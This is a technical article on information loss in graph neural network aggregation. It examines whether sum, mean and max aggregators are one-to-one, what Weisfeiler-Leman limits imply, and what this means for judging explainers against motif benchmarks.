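# Information Loss in Graph Neural Network Aggregation and Its Consequences for Explanation

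## Graph neural networks, node embeddings and explanations

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a collection of nodes with edges between some of them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the members of a social network and their friendships. The survey *Graph Learning* by Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025) lists drug discovery, fraud detection and recommender systems among the uses. The network can output a label for a single node, such as whether an account is fraudulent, or for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

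A graph neural network outputs a label without a reason for it. Researchers have therefore built tools called explainers, which take a trained network and one of its predictions and mark a small part of the graph as the reason for that prediction. Some explainers use the vectors that the network has computed for the nodes. The network can compute the same vector for nodes with different surroundings, which raises the question of whether an explanation can still include evidence that the vectors have lost.

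### Message passing

Write $V$ for the nodes of a graph, $E$ for its edges and $N(v)$ for the neighbours of node $v$, the nodes that share an edge with it. Each node starts with a feature vector $x_v$, which for an atom might encode the chemical element. The network updates these vectors in layers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ as two steps, aggregate and then combine:

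$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

with $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. The aggregator squeezes the neighbours' vectors from the previous layer into one vector $a_v^{(k)}$, and a second function merges that with the node's own vector. Repeating this over several layers is message passing, and the vector that a node has at the end is its node embedding.

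The double braces stand for a multiset, an unordered collection in which elements can repeat. Formally, it is a pair $(S, m)$, where $S$ is the set of distinct elements and $m$ gives the number of times each occurs. An atom with two carbon neighbours and one oxygen neighbour has the multiset {{C, C, O}}, which differs from {{C, O}} even though both have the same distinct elements.

A multiset has no order, so the aggregator must give the same result however the neighbours are listed. Sum, mean and maximum all satisfy this requirement. Among the best-known designs, the graph convolutional network (GCN) uses a weighted mean, GraphSAGE a mean or a maximum, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) a sum. A function is one-to-one, or injective, if it never gives two different inputs the same output, and not every aggregator is injective.

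After $L$ layers, a node's embedding depends only on the part of the graph within $L$ steps of it, called its receptive field. For example, take a path of four nodes, a, b, c and d, with the feature 1 at a and 0 at the others, and let each layer add a node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values. The first layer turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), the second gives (2, 2, 1, 0), and the third gives (4, 5, 3, 1). Node a affects node d only in the third layer because they are three edges apart. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) used this fact to build an early general-purpose explainer. The receptive field contains everything the network uses for its prediction at a node, so the search for an explanation can be limited to that region.

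For a node label, a classifier takes the node's embedding as its input. For a graph label, a readout function first turns all the node embeddings into one vector,

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\left(\{\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in V\}\}\right),$$

often by summing or averaging them.

### What an explanation may be asked to show

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained network's prediction without changing the network. On graphs, it is usually a subgraph. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and let the mask $M$ be a matrix of zeros and ones that marks the edges to keep. The entrywise product $A \odot M$ is the adjacency matrix of the graph with only those edges. Trying every mask is impractical even on small graphs, since 25 edges allow $2^{25}$ masks, or about 33 million. Explainers therefore commonly compute a soft mask, which gives each edge a score between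 0 and 1, and then keep the highest-scoring edges.

People want such a subgraph to show at least three things: what the network used, what causes the label in the world, and what a knowledgeable person expects to see. These can differ. For example, a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations may have learned to go by size, if the mutagenic molecules in its training data happened to be larger than the rest. A subgraph showing what the network used would then cover the whole molecule, though the cause of the mutations could still be a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens). A chemist would probably expect to see the nitro group marked, but chemists can also be wrong about causes.

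*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the phenomenon. It tests an explanation of the model by whether the subgraph reproduces the label the network predicted, and an explanation of the phenomenon by whether the subgraph reproduces the true label. The two tests coincide on every input the network gets right, so the distinction is easy to miss when the network is accurate. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) uses *plausibility* for the match between an explanation and what a person would take to be the right one. *Faithfulness* is how far the explanation reflects what the network used.

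Researchers test faithfulness by altering the graph and running the network again. An explanation is sufficient if keeping it keeps the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Longa and colleagues measure both through the probability $p$ that the network assigns to the class it predicted. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$ they compute

$$p(G) - p(R) \quad \text{(sufficiency)}, \qquad p(G) - p(G \setminus R) \quad \text{(necessity)}.$$

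The sufficiency difference should be near 0 and the necessity difference near 1. Because the explanations are soft masks, each mask is cut at 99 thresholds and the results are averaged.

Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic whenever it contains at least one nitro group, and a particular molecule has two. One group alone is sufficient but not necessary, because the network would make the same prediction from the other. The pair is both sufficient and necessary. So is the entire molecule, and *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations, acknowledges that the full input counts as a faithful explanation. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) define a stricter form of necessity, under which every change to the explanation must change the output. The pair of nitro groups fails that test because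 deleting one of them leaves the output unchanged.

The choice of test also affects faithfulness scores in practice, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which deletions produced it. Azzolin and colleagues compared short and padded versions of explanations from GSAT, a self-explaining network (one that first selects a subgraph and then predicts from it). A common necessity measure, which deletes a random share of the explanation's edges, rose from 18 out of 100 when the explanation held the top 30 per cent of edges to 21 when it held the top 90 per cent. A measure that deletes the same number of edges whatever the explanation's size fell from 54 to 34.

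### Benchmarks with a known motif

Sufficiency and necessity can be measured without knowing the correct explanation in advance. Many comparisons of explainers still require a known correct explanation, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that real data seldom has one. Researchers therefore usually build graphs around a motif, a small subgraph that determines the label. Ying and colleagues made BA-Community and Tree-Cycles this way, and Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) added BA-2Motifs in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Both groups also used MUTAG, a dataset of real molecules.

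| Benchmark | What the network labels | Background | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 graphs of about 25 nodes, 2 classes | a random graph | a house or a five-node cycle, which decides the class |
| BA-Community | the nodes of one graph, 8 classes | two random graphs of 300 nodes, each with 80 motifs | a house |
| Tree-Cycles | the nodes of one graph, 2 classes | a balanced binary tree | a six-node cycle |
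| MUTAG | 4,337 molecules, 2 classes | the rest of the molecule | an NH₂ or NO₂ group |

A house is a square with a triangular roof, and has five nodes and six edges. "BA" refers to the Barabási–Albert model, which grows a random graph by attaching new nodes preferentially to those that already have many edges. In BA-Community, a node's class depends on its position relative to the house (top, middle, bottom or outside) and on which of the graph's two halves it belongs to, and the node features differ between the halves. One half alone is a benchmark called BA-Shapes.

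MUTAG is the odd one out, because nobody planted its motifs. Ying and colleagues counted it a success when their explainer marked a carbon ring together with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. A year later Luo and colleagues counted the ring as a mistake, on the ground that rings occur in mutagenic and harmless molecules alike, and they took only the two groups as the motif. They also left the harmless molecules out of the scoring, since those have no motif to find. Both judgements rest on chemistry and on the data, and neither on what the network used. (The name is a trap as well. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) reserves it for a set of 188 molecules and lists the set of 4,337 as Mutagenicity.)

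To score an explainer, researchers treat the motif's edges as positives and all other edges as negatives, then compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the explainer's edge scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-motif edge, with a tie counting as half. If two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-motif edges score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the motif edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

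The AUC overstates how well an explainer performs when the motif is a small part of a large graph. Suppose a graph has 600 edges, six of them in a house, and an explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the house edges next. Each house edge still ranks above 588 of the 594 edges outside the house, so the AUC is 0.99, yet a user who looks at the top six edges sees no part of the house. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*. For the nodes at the shoulders of the houses, its average AUC was 0.98, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are correct, was 0.51.

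Even with a better-behaved score, an edge ranking that agrees with the motif is a faithful explanation only if the network uses the motif. The label depends only on the motif, so an accurate network must have learned something about it. Longa and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they discard every network with a training accuracy below 95 per cent. But the network need not have learned the whole motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested parts of the house motif on a three-layer GCN and found that, for shoulder nodes, the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the full house.

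If a network uses only the triangle, a perfectly faithful explainer gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and every other edge 0. The other three house edges then tie with the background edges, so the AUC is 0.75. A program that ignored the network and always marked the whole house would get an AUC of 1.

One fix is to change the task so that part of the motif is no longer enough to identify the class. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of BA-2Motifs in which a third of the graphs are missing one motif edge and form an additional class. A network can no longer recognise the house class by finding a triangle, since some damaged houses still contain one. The original two-class version remains common, though, and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) still treats the motifs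 in that version as the ground truth that a successful method should highlight.

Agreement with the motif therefore measures plausibility, the term Longa and colleagues use. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses the term in the same way. The paper's network computes its output as an exact sum of contributions, which makes its explanations faithful, and the paper reports the AUC against the motif separately, under plausibility. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), however, in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, report the AUC on motif edges for all four benchmarks in the table above under the heading "explanation faithfulness".

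### The claim about lossy aggregation

The same paper contains the claim at issue, in a remark on a theorem about local explainers. These explainers use only a node's surroundings within a fixed distance to determine whether it belongs in the explanation. Huang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such explainers are not optimal in tasks where any of several motifs can produce the label. The remark extends the criticism to tasks with a single motif. Even there, they argue, post-hoc methods that rely on the network's node embeddings would do worse than they could, because the aggregator that produces the embeddings is "not a one-to-one function" and may lose information. They give no separate proof of this, but point to simulations, which they score by AUC against the motif.

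If the aggregator is not one-to-one, nodes with different neighbourhoods can receive the same embedding. An explainer whose only input is a pair of node embeddings must then give the same score to any two edges whose end nodes have matching embeddings. This is a mistake if one edge belongs in the explanation and the other does not. Lossy aggregation alone does not guarantee that such a pair of edges exists, and whether scoring them equally is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. The network's prediction depends on the same embeddings, so a distinction missing from them may be needed to find the motif even though it played no part in the prediction.

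## When sum, mean and max aggregation are one-to-one

Huang and colleagues criticise post-hoc explainers on the premise that a graph neural network's aggregator is not one-to-one. Whether that is true depends on the aggregator, how the network encodes each neighbour before aggregating, whether the features are categorical or continuous, and how many neighbours a node can have. Examining a single aggregation step is enough to work most of this out.

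### Small neighbourhoods that collide

Suppose each neighbour carries a single number. The three common aggregators then give these outputs:

| Neighbours' values | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| {{1, 3}} | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| {{2, 2}} | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| {{1, 1, 3, 3}} | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| {{1, 1, 3}} | 5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| {{1, 3, 3}} | 7 | 2.33 | 3 |

The max separates {{1, 3}} from {{2, 2}}, but the sum and the mean do not. Duplicating every neighbour, from {{1, 3}} to {{1, 1, 3, 3}}, changes only the sum. The max also does not separate {{1, 1, 3}} from {{1, 3, 3}}, because it is 3 for both.

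Some of these collisions happen only because each input is encoded as a single number. If 1, 2 and 3 stand for three chemical elements, the fact that 1 + 3 equals 2 + 2 has no chemical meaning. A one-hot encoding instead gives each element its own coordinate, so the three become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). {{1, 3}} then sums to (1, 0, 1) and {{2, 2}} to (0, 2, 0), and their means differ too.

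With one-hot features, the sum preserves the count of each element. The mean preserves only the proportions, so {{1, 3}} and {{1, 1, 3, 3}} still share the output (½, 0, ½). The max preserves only which elements are present, so {{1, 1, 3}} and {{1, 3, 3}} both give (1, 0, 1). Xu and colleagues prove that no encoding lets a mean or a max preserve more than this. Their encoding for the max needs a separate coordinate for every possible element. Without separate coordinates, as in the table above, the max preserves only the largest value.

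The mean therefore loses only the total number of neighbours. A network that also receives this number, the node's degree, can multiply the mean by it to recover the sum. Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, generalise this to other one-to-one functions of the degree. They prefer the logarithm because multiplying by the degree itself at every layer makes the values grow exponentially. The mean also loses little when features rarely repeat, because different neighbourhoods then seldom have the same proportions of each feature.

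Xu and colleagues tested a case in which the mean loses all information that could distinguish the graphs. They classified graphs of Reddit discussions, where nodes are users and edges join users who replied to each other, and they gave every node the same feature. The mean of identical vectors is that same vector, so a mean-based network computes the same embedding for every node of every graph. It scored 50.0 per cent on a two-class dataset and 20.0 per cent on a five-class one, which is chance. The sum-based network scored 92.4 and 57.5 per cent. When the researchers used node degrees as features, the mean-based network improved only to 71.2 and 41.3 per cent, although in principle it could then have recovered the sum.

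The other seven datasets had more informative features, such as atom types or degrees. On these, the mean was at most six percentage points behind the sum, and on one it was two points ahead.

### An encoding that makes the sum one-to-one

One-hot features are one way to make a sum one-to-one. Xu and colleagues' Lemma 5 is more general and has two conditions. The features must come from a countable set, meaning that one could number all the possible features 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the neighbourhoods must have bounded size. Under these conditions there is an encoding $f$ for which

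$$h(X) = \sum_{x \in X} f(x)$$

takes a different value for every multiset $X$. Any function of the multiset is then also a function of this sum.

The proof works like decimal notation. Suppose no node has more than nine neighbours, and let $f(a) = 0.1$, $f(b) = 0.01$ and $f(c) = 0.001$. Then {{a, a, b}} sums to 0.21 and {{a, b, b}} to 0.12, so each digit counts the neighbours of one type. The limit of nine prevents carrying, since ten neighbours of type b would sum to 0.1, the same as one neighbour of type a. In general, $f(x) = N^{-Z(x)}$, where $Z(x)$ is the position of $x$ in the list and $N$ is larger than any neighbourhood. If a, b and c stand for the values 1, 2 and 3, this encoding also removes the first collision in the table, since {{1, 3}} becomes 0.101 and {{2, 2}} becomes 0.02.

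Numerical precision limits how many types of neighbour this encoding can distinguish on a computer. Single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, hold about seven significant decimal digits, enough for about seven types. With an eighth type, eight neighbours of the first type and one of the eighth sum to 0.80000001, which single precision rounds to the same number as 0.8. Double precision has room for about fifteen types. If a node can have up to 99 neighbours, each type needs two digits, and the limits fall to three types in single precision and seven in double. Even MUTAG, a small dataset of 188 molecules, has seven node labels, and NCI1, another chemical dataset in Xu and colleagues' tests, has 37.

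Real networks avoid this problem by using vectors with many coordinates. But the lemma establishes only that a suitable encoding exists. Training adjusts the encoding to lower the prediction error, which doesn't require keeping two neighbourhoods distinct if the same prediction is right for both. A trained network with a sum aggregator can therefore lose as much information in practice as one with a mean.

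Some networks cannot represent a suitable encoding. Many designs apply only a linear map and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) before they sum. Xu and colleagues show that, without a constant term, such a network gives {{1, 1, 1, 1, 1}} and {{2, 3}} the same sum whatever its weights. For positive inputs, a coordinate with weight $w$ outputs $wx$ if $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so both multisets sum to $5w$ or both sum to 0. A constant term lets the network distinguish them. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ sums to 0 for the first multiset and 3 for the second.

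A layer can also lose information in the combine step. If a network adds a node's own vector to the sum over its neighbours, a node of type a with one neighbour of type b gets the same vector as a node of type b with one neighbour of type a. GIN multiplies the node's own vector by $1 + \varepsilon$ before adding it. With the digit encoding, any irrational $\varepsilon$ prevents the collision. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, a version with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0 did slightly better on test data than one that learned $\varepsilon$ (92.4 against 92.2 per cent on the two-class Reddit dataset), so the task evidently did not need the distinctions lost by fixing $\varepsilon$ at 0.

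### One network for graphs of every size

Lemma 5 assumes a bound on neighbourhood size, so it does not prove that sum-based networks can always do whatever mean-based and max-based ones can, although it is often read that way. *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* (Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe, 2023) proves that sum-based networks cannot do this when a single network has to handle graphs of all sizes.

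Their simplest counterexample is a star whose centre has the value 0 and whose $k$ leaves each have the value $c$. The network should output $c$ at the centre. A mean aggregator does this in one step, but no sum-based network can approximate the answer for all $k$ and $c$.

The sum preserves the evidence here. Each leaf can pass on the pair $(1, c)$, so the centre receives $(k, kc)$, which determines $c$. But to obtain $c$ the network must divide $kc$ by $k$, and a network made of linear maps and ReLUs cannot approximate division over an unbounded range. So an aggregator can preserve all the information in a form that the rest of the network cannot use.

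Rosenbluth and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 stars with $k$ and $c$ up to 100, then tested them on values up to 1,000. The mean-based network's relative error stayed below 0.0001. For stars with 500 leaves, the sum-based network's relative error was about 1, no better than always answering 0, even when $c$ was within the training range.

On other tasks, sum aggregation has the advantage. When all features are equal, a sum-based network can trivially count a node's neighbours across graphs of all sizes, but mean-based and max-based networks cannot. If the features lie between 0 and 1, a sum-based network can also approximate any mean-based or max-based network as closely as desired. However, in Rosenbluth and colleagues' construction, the size of the sum-based network grows exponentially with the number of layers in the network it approximates.

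A network that combines two aggregators can also compute more than a network that uses either one alone, even on graphs without informative features. Suppose a node has $k$ neighbours, each attached to the same $c$ further nodes, and the network must output $c$ at the original node. It can use a sum to count the nodes around each neighbour and then a mean to average those counts. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that sums alone cannot approximate the answer for all $k$ and $c$.

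### Real-valued features

Lemma 5 also requires countable features, which excludes quantities such as distances or electric charges that can take any real value. Xu and colleagues left that case open. Corso and colleagues studied it for continuous aggregators, where a small change in a neighbour's value makes only a small change in the output. They prove that telling apart all multisets of $n$ real numbers takes at least $n$ continuous aggregators that each output one number.

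Even with only two neighbours, a continuous aggregator that outputs a single number cannot be one-to-one. The neighbours' values can change smoothly from {{0, 2}} to {{0, 3}}, then to {{1, 3}}, then to {{1, 2}}, and back to {{0, 2}}, without repeating any multiset before the return. The output must also return to its starting value without jumping. If it changes along the way, it must pass back through the same values, so two different multisets share an output. If it never changes, every multiset on the route has the same output.

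The sum and the sum of squares together determine the values of two neighbours. For example, {{1, 3}} and {{2, 2}} both have sum 4, but their sums of squares are 10 and 8. If $x + y = s$ and $x^2 + y^2 = q$, then $xy = (s^2 - q)/2$, so $x$ and $y$ are the roots of $t^2 - st + xy = 0$. For three neighbours, one adds the sum of cubes, and so on for larger neighbourhoods.

Under this result, a sum of vectors can still be lossless on real-valued features if the vectors are long enough, because each coordinate of the sum counts as one of Corso and colleagues' aggregators. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) establishes the required length for networks that encode each element continuously, add up the encodings and process the total. To represent every continuous function of up to $M$ real numbers, the encodings need $M$ dimensions, and $M$ dimensions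 suffice. The result first appeared in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019).

Wagstaff and colleagues construct functions for which such a network, with one dimension fewer, has a worst error no smaller than that of a model that always outputs 0. This result concerns only the worst input, so the network does not necessarily do badly on typical data.

Jegelka (2022) points out in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* that the encodings must be at least as wide as the largest number of neighbours any node has. Xu and colleagues used 64 hidden units for their social networks, which would be too narrow for a node with 100 neighbours if those neighbours carried arbitrary real numbers.

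The aggregated vector needs even more dimensions when each neighbour has several real-valued features. For $N$ neighbours with $D$ features each, *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) derives a dimension on the order of $ND$ for a restricted class of multisets, and cites $2N(D+1)+1$ from earlier work. With ten neighbours and 64 features, the second formula gives 1,301 dimensions.

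The theorems concern all possible real values, but a particular dataset has finitely many nodes and may contain no collisions. Even then, some of its neighbourhoods may get very similar outputs. A classifier or an explainer that works from the embeddings then has to detect a tiny difference, which can be nearly as hard as if there were no difference. Xu and colleagues' theory does not cover the distance between embeddings, which they mention as a question for future work.

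*Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Karaletsos, 2021) works around the limit on single aggregators by multiplying each neighbour's vector by random noise before aggregating. Without noise, {{x, x}} and {{x, x, x}} have the same mean. With independent noise on each neighbour, the mean over three varies less than the mean over two, so the distributions of the outputs differ. A single noisy output does not reveal this difference.

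### Fixed aggregation that rivals trained networks

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, tested how much these losses matter for prediction by removing the learning from aggregation. For every node, they computed fixed statistics of its neighbours' features, such as the mean, sum, max and min, then repeated the operation on the results to reach nodes two steps away, and so on. They joined these statistics with the node's original features in one row and trained an ordinary neural network on the rows. For Cora, a citation network with 1,433 features per paper, four statistics over three steps make a row of 18,629 numbers.

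They first prove that a plain sum over immediate neighbours is one-to-one if the distinct feature vectors are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero). One-hot features are a special case. For example, with feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), two neighbours with the first vector and one with the second sum to (3, 1). The dot product of (3, 1) with (1, 1) is 4, and dividing by 2, the squared length of (1, 1), recovers the count of two. The same calculation with (1, −1) gives one. The mean carries the same information if the row also includes the node's degree.

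The assumption is strong. A space of $F$ dimensions can contain at most $F$ non-zero orthogonal vectors, and Pubmed, another citation network in the study, has 19,717 nodes but only 500 features. The theorem could apply there only if thousands of nodes had exactly the same features as other nodes.

Even with one-hot features, the guarantee ends after the first step. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and consider a node with two neighbours. In one graph, the first neighbour leads on to {{a, a}} and the second to {{b, b}}. In another graph, each leads on to {{a, b}}. Repeated sums give

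$$(2,0) + (0,2) = (2,2), \qquad (1,1) + (1,1) = (2,2),$$

so the output still contains the total of each type but no longer which neighbour led to which nodes. Repeated means and repeated maxima collide on this pair as well.

A nonlinear function between the two steps can prevent the collision. For example, squaring each coordinate before the second sum gives (4, 4) for the first graph and (2, 2) for the second. A trained network can learn such a function, but a chain of plain sums does not include one. Giving every possible neighbourhood its own one-hot code also prevents the collision, but the number of codes grows quickly. Seven types and up to nine neighbours already allow more than 11,000 neighbourhoods.

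Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz also tried an aggregation that loses nothing. It comes from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which expresses continuous functions of several variables through functions of one variable. The construction interleaves the digits of its inputs. In decimal, 0.35 and 0.71 become 0.3751, from which both numbers can be recovered. Corso and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it because it is not continuous. Combining 0.4999 with 0.71 gives 0.4791909, while combining 0.5 with 0.71 gives 0.5701, and the gap stays at about 0.09 however close the first number comes to 0.5 from below. The result also depends on the order of the neighbours, and the experiments used the order in the data.

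The table compares both kinds of fixed aggregation with a classifier that uses only the node's own features and with the best of three trained graph networks. The three networks are GCN, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), which averages neighbours with learned weights. Scores are test accuracies in per cent, except for Minesweeper, where they are AUC times 100.

| Dataset | Own features only | Fixed, lossy | Fixed, lossless | Best trained network |
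|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Computer | 87.8 | 94.0 | 87.6 | 93.9 |
| Amazon-Photo | 93.6 | 96.5 | 93.7 | 96.5 |
| Pubmed | 68.2 | 81.0 | 41.1 | 80.0 |
| Cora | 58.6 | 82.8 | 29.8 | 84.4 |
| Minesweeper | 51.7 | 90.0 | 52.2 | 97.7 |
| Roman-Empire | 66.4 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

The lossless aggregation did badly almost everywhere. On the two Amazon datasets it scored about the same as a classifier with no access to the neighbours. On Cora it did far worse than such a classifier, and by the end of training its accuracy on the training data was 14.3 per cent, which is chance for seven classes. The aggregation had preserved all the information, but training could not make use of it. Only on Roman-Empire did the lossless version beat every lossy one, which suggests that ordinary statistics discard something useful on that dataset, but it closed only about two of the thirteen points between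 fixed aggregation and the best trained network.

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz report that lossy fixed aggregation rivals or beats the trained networks on 12 of 14 benchmarks. That count is a little generous, because it includes Cora and Citeseer, where fixed aggregation trailed by about 1.5 and 2.2 points. By their own breakdown, fixed aggregation was better on five benchmarks, level (within the error or one percentage point) on five, and behind on four. The large gaps are on Minesweeper and Roman-Empire, where the trained networks had 9 to 15 layers and extra connections that let a node's own vector bypass the aggregation. Fixed aggregation did best with four steps on Minesweeper and two on Roman-Empire.

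Most of the benefit came from the immediate neighbours. On Cora, one step of aggregation raised accuracy from 58.6 to 81.1 per cent, and on Minesweeper it raised the AUC from 51.7 to 88.2. The mean alone was often among the best choices.

On Amazon-Photo, accuracy fell from 96.5 to 92.4 per cent when the classifier received only the last step instead of every step separately. A trained network's final node embedding has no separate record of the earlier steps unless the design adds one, so the success of these long rows does not show that a final embedding would hold the same evidence.

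The study gives good reason to doubt that a lossy aggregator must have discarded what a prediction needs. But its benchmarks all concern node labels, and most have rich features, unlike the Reddit graphs with identical features, so the mean loses least on them. In preliminary results on four newer GraphLand datasets, without full tuning, fixed aggregation trailed GAT on all four, by 31.2 to 46.2 per cent on the worst. GAT's own aggregator is not one-to-one either, since a weighted average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. Its lead must therefore come from learning which neighbours to weight rather than from preserving the whole neighbourhood.

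## What is lost over several layers of message passing

A graph neural network can give the same embedding to nodes with different surroundings, even if every aggregation step is one-to-one, because messages carry no record of the route they took. A message that has crossed three edges may have come from a node three steps away or gone around a triangle and returned to its starting point. If all the nodes have the same features, the network computes the same vector in both cases.

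### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

An algorithm from 1968 determines exactly which nodes message passing has to confuse. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, or colour refinement, tries to show that two graphs are not isomorphic, which means that no renaming of the nodes turns one graph into the other. It works in rounds:

1. Give every node a colour that stands for its feature.
2. For each node, write down its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
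3. Replace each distinct combination with a new colour, using the same code for both graphs.
4. Count the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ between the graphs, they are not isomorphic. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

As a formula, the colour of node $v$ after round $t$ is

$$c_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{HASH}\left(c_v^{(t-1)}, \{\{c_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\}\right),$$

where HASH is a one-to-one function. The colours stop splitting into finer groups after at most as many rounds as there are nodes, so the test can end there.

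For example, one round is enough to distinguish a path of four nodes from a star with one centre and three leaves, when all nodes start with the same feature. After that round, a node's colour reflects its number of neighbours. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three.

The test cannot separate a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, again with identical features. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. If all the nodes start out white, each of the twelve has the combination (white, {{white, white}}) in the first round, so all twelve get the same new colour. The same thing happens in every later round.

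Message passing fails here for the same reason. Every node starts with the same vector $x$, so the first layer computes the same function of $x$ and {{x, x}} at all twelve nodes. Each later layer therefore also has identical inputs at every node. This holds for any aggregator, any weights and any depth. For example, if each layer adds a node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values, a starting value of 1 becomes 3, then 9, then 27 at every node of both graphs. The readout then receives six copies of the same vector from either graph.

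The same collision can occur inside a single graph. If the ring and the two triangles form one graph of twelve nodes, the ring nodes still share an embedding with the triangle nodes, so no message-passing network could learn to label the nodes that lie in a triangle.

A single distinctive feature can prevent the collision. If one node in each graph is coloured red, the counts still agree after one round: one red node, two nodes next to it and three others. The second round separates the graphs because the red node's two neighbours are next to each other in the triangle, while in the ring each of them is next to one of the three others.

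### The upper bound and how a network reaches it

Xu and colleagues prove that if a message-passing network gives any two graphs different embeddings, the test also separates them. The proof is by induction on the layers. Suppose nodes with the same colour after $k-1$ rounds always have the same vector after $k-1$ layers. If two nodes share a colour after round $k$, then because HASH is one-to-one, they had the same colour after round $k-1$ and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. Layer $k$ therefore receives the same inputs at both nodes and produces the same output.

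*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* also shows that, for features from a countable set, a network separates all graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test separates if its aggregator, combine step and readout are all one-to-one and it has enough layers. GIN can meet these conditions with suitable weights. A mean-based network cannot, and it does not even separate the path from the star when all nodes have identical features.

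Graphs that the test cannot tell apart are rare in practice. Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025), in *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, ran it on seven datasets, including Reddit discussions, proteins and the molecules of MUTAG. It separated all the non-isomorphic graphs in six of the datasets and more than 99.99 per cent in the seventh, the full ZINC dataset of molecules. These figures are for whole graphs, but an explainer that scores edges has to tell nodes apart. Many nodes in a graph can share a colour even when the graph's set of colours is unique.

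Separating more graphs also does not guarantee better predictions. Xu and colleagues compared their networks with a classifier that counts the colours from the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. No network fitted the training data better than this classifier. On test data, the classifier trailed GIN by 11.4 percentage points on the two-class Reddit dataset but led by 3.3 points on NCI1. A trained network can give similar neighbourhoods similar vectors, whereas two colours can only be equal or different.

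### A fixed model on growing graphs

Under Xu and colleagues' conditions, a suitable network exists for graphs up to a given size, but larger graphs may require a different one. Rosenbluth's *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) keeps the model fixed and counts how many nodes it can distinguish as the graphs grow.

The proof counts the bits needed to store the results of aggregation on a graph of $n$ nodes that all have the feature 1. The sum of $n$ whole numbers of $k$ bits each is less than $n \cdot 2^k$, so it takes about $\log_2 n + k$ bits. For example, the sum of 1,000 ten-bit numbers fits into 20 bits. A maximum takes no more bits than the longest input. Between aggregations, the model applies small neural networks with fixed weights, which lengthen the numbers by at most a constant factor.

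Since the number of layers is also fixed, all the aggregated values for one node together take $O(\log n)$ bits, meaning at most $c \log_2 n$ for some constant $c$ that depends on the model. These values determine the node's embedding, because all nodes start with the same feature. The number of different embeddings is therefore at most about

$$2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c,$$

which is polynomial in $n$. The same bound applies to embeddings of whole graphs if the readout is also a sum, mean or maximum.

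Two rounds of colour refinement separate far more nodes than this. In Rosenbluth's example, a central node is joined to $n$ middle nodes, and each middle node is joined to between 1 and $n$ outer nodes. The first round gives each middle node a colour for its number of neighbours. The second gives the centre a colour for the whole multiset of those numbers. There are

$$\binom{2n-1}{n-1}$$

such multisets, which is 92,378 for $n = 10$ and about $5 \times 10^{28}$ for $n = 50$. Telling them apart takes 17 bits in the first case and 96 in the second, and the requirement keeps growing in proportion to $n$. A fixed model's supply of bits grows only with $\log n$, so the share of these cases that it can separate shrinks towards zero.

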